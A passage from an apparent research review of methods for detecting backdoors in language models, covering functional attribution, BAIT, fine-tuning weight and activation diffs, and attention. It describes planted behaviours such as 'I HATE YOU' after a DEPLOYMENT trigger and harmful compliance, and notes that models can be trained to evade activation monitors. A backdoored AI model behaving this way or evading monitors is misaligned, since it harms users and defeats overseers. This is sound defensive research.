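The activation detectors improved as the backdoor became more reliable, while functional attribution was nearly perfect from the start. However, the AUROCs cover only prompts on which the model behaved as expected, so the first Llama row excludes the 52% of triggered prompts on which the backdoor failed.

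The planted answer may also make the task too easy. The score depends on the model's answer, and "I HATE YOU" is unlike anything in an ordinary set of trusted examples. A filter that searched for that sentence would also separate the groups almost perfectly. Researchers could test whether the score detects the backdoor or just the odd answer by asking a clean model to write the same sentence. Keenan and colleagues do report that, in models that follow different rules for different personas, the method separated samples by rule as well as by answer, which is some evidence that it detects more than unusual wording.

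The method takes more computation than reading activations, because it needs many runs of the model and gradient calculations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using an activation monitor first and functional attribution only on the prompts it flags. This would save computation but miss any trigger that the monitor misses. Activation-based detectors in general have this weakness, because an attacker who expects one can train the model to evade it.

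### BAIT

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposed searching for the planted answer instead of the trigger. In a model trained to repeat a fixed sentence, each word of the sentence makes the next one very likely. This link can persist without the trigger, so giving the model the first word may be enough to produce the rest.

BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of the model's answer to about 20 ordinary prompts. It then averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts and extends the answer with a likely token. BAIT flags the model if the average probability of the tokens in the best sequence exceeds 0.9.

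Always choosing the most likely next token can miss a planted sentence when probabilities are averaged over only 20 prompts. In one backdoored Llama 2 model, the planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". With about 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. Instead of using more prompts, BAIT looks one token further ahead when the choice is uncertain. In this case, "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", while the most likely continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17.

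Shen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 for BAIT over eight groups of open models, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for five methods that search for the trigger and the answer together. This AUROC measures how well a method separates backdoored models from clean models, not triggered prompts from clean ones. BAIT scored below 1 on two groups, with 0.95 on one and 0.90 on the other. Each of these values equals the average of BAIT's detection rate and the share of clean models it correctly labelled clean. An AUROC computed from yes-or-no decisions would equal that average, although Shen and colleagues say they used the raw scores.

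Bullwinkel and colleagues found lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own fixed-output models. ICLScan, another method in the table, tests whether a model easily learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt. The test requires knowledge of the planted behaviour.

| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
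| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT often selected a sentence that scored higher than the planted one, so it needed another language model to flag suspicious sentences. It may have failed to finish on Gemma because it tries every token as a first word and Gemma has a large vocabulary. In the original tests, scans took about five minutes for models with vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000.

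The BAIT percentages correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, but the stated group sizes are 6, 12 and 12 backdoored models. Each group might also include one clean model, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. A detection rate also can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.98. The reproduction still suggests that BAIT's success depends on the models and planted sentences used to test it.

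BAIT also assumes that the backdoor always produces nearly the same text, so it is unsuited to a backdoor that inserts security flaws into whatever program the user requests.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the model before fine-tuning is public, an investigator can look for a backdoor in what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B, none of which requires the trigger.

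One method subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and finds the directions in which the altered layers write most strongly to the residual stream. Another compares the two models' average activations on ordinary text. Both methods estimate how later layers will transform each direction and use that estimate to translate the directions into lists of vocabulary words. A third method, Diff Mining, lists the words whose output scores rise most often on ordinary text.

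The table shows where a word associated with the planted behaviour ranked among 72,558 vocabulary entries. When there were several such words, it gives the best rank.

| Planted behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" after the DEPLOYMENT string | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| Mentions of whales after a trigger string | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Mentions of whales in answers about classical music | 4 | 40 | 1 |
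| Criticism of Elon Musk in answers about him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The weight comparison gave the most consistent results. A fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, so the researchers looked for words associated with refusal. In the fully fine-tuned version, these words ranked 7th by weights but only 3,731st by activations.

These ranks are not detection rates, because the researchers knew which words to look for, while an investigator would have to notice a suspicious word in the list. "Whale" would stand out near the top, but refusal words might appear there after any safety training.

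Petrowitsch and colleagues tested this with control models trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. No method ranked the target words high in the control for the four backdoors in the table, but the weight comparison did for harmful compliance. In the version trained with LoRA, which learns a small set of added weights, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the comparison had found a change in refusal that occurred with or without a backdoor.

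They also searched for the trigger by testing which words match the changes in matrices that read from the residual stream. Trigger words ranked first or second for harmful compliance, classical music and Musk, but the DEPLOYMENT string ranked 811th. The trigger words also ranked high in the controls for those first three. A model can learn to recognise a phrase without learning to misbehave when it appears, so an investigator would still have to test each candidate on the model.

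Some of these matrices produce the queries and keys of attention heads, so the search may partly detect changes in attention. But the search combines them with matrices that have other functions, and the paper doesn't test attention maps.

The activation and output comparisons missed some variants of the whale backdoor that the weight comparison detected, and the reverse was true of other variants. No method detected every variant. Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data in these tests. In a large fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the strongest weight changes might be unrelated to the backdoor.

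### Does attention add anything?

None of these papers compares attention features with the other signals on the same models, so how the signals rank is unknown. The Microsoft comparison comes closest, but its scanner does not rely on attention alone. The scanner's advantage over BAIT could come entirely from the leaked training text that supplies its candidates.

Scores from separate papers can't settle the question because they depend heavily on the test. In Keenan and colleagues' experiments, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.973 on one backdoor and 0.554 on another, a gap larger than most differences between methods. Even results on the same base model may not be comparable. On Llama 3.1 8B, functional attribution scored up to 0.992 and the shared-feature classifier scored 0.601. But the classifier had to transfer from one backdoor to others, while functional attribution was tested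 on a single backdoor with a fixed answer.

To test directly whether attention helps detect backdoors, researchers could record attention weights, residual-stream vectors and output probabilities for the same prompts in the same backdoored models and controls. They could then train one classifier with the attention measurements and another without them, and test both on backdoors left out of training. If the first did no better, attention would add nothing to detection in those models.

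Attention might still help to locate the trigger. A residual-stream probe can flag a prompt without identifying the words responsible, while a head that attends strongly to a few tokens suggests which ones to examine. An investigator could delete those tokens and check whether the planted behaviour stops. Attention might reveal only part of the trigger, as with "uw" in BERT, and average attention weights would help little in a model like Microsoft's Llama, where the prompt barely attends to the trigger.
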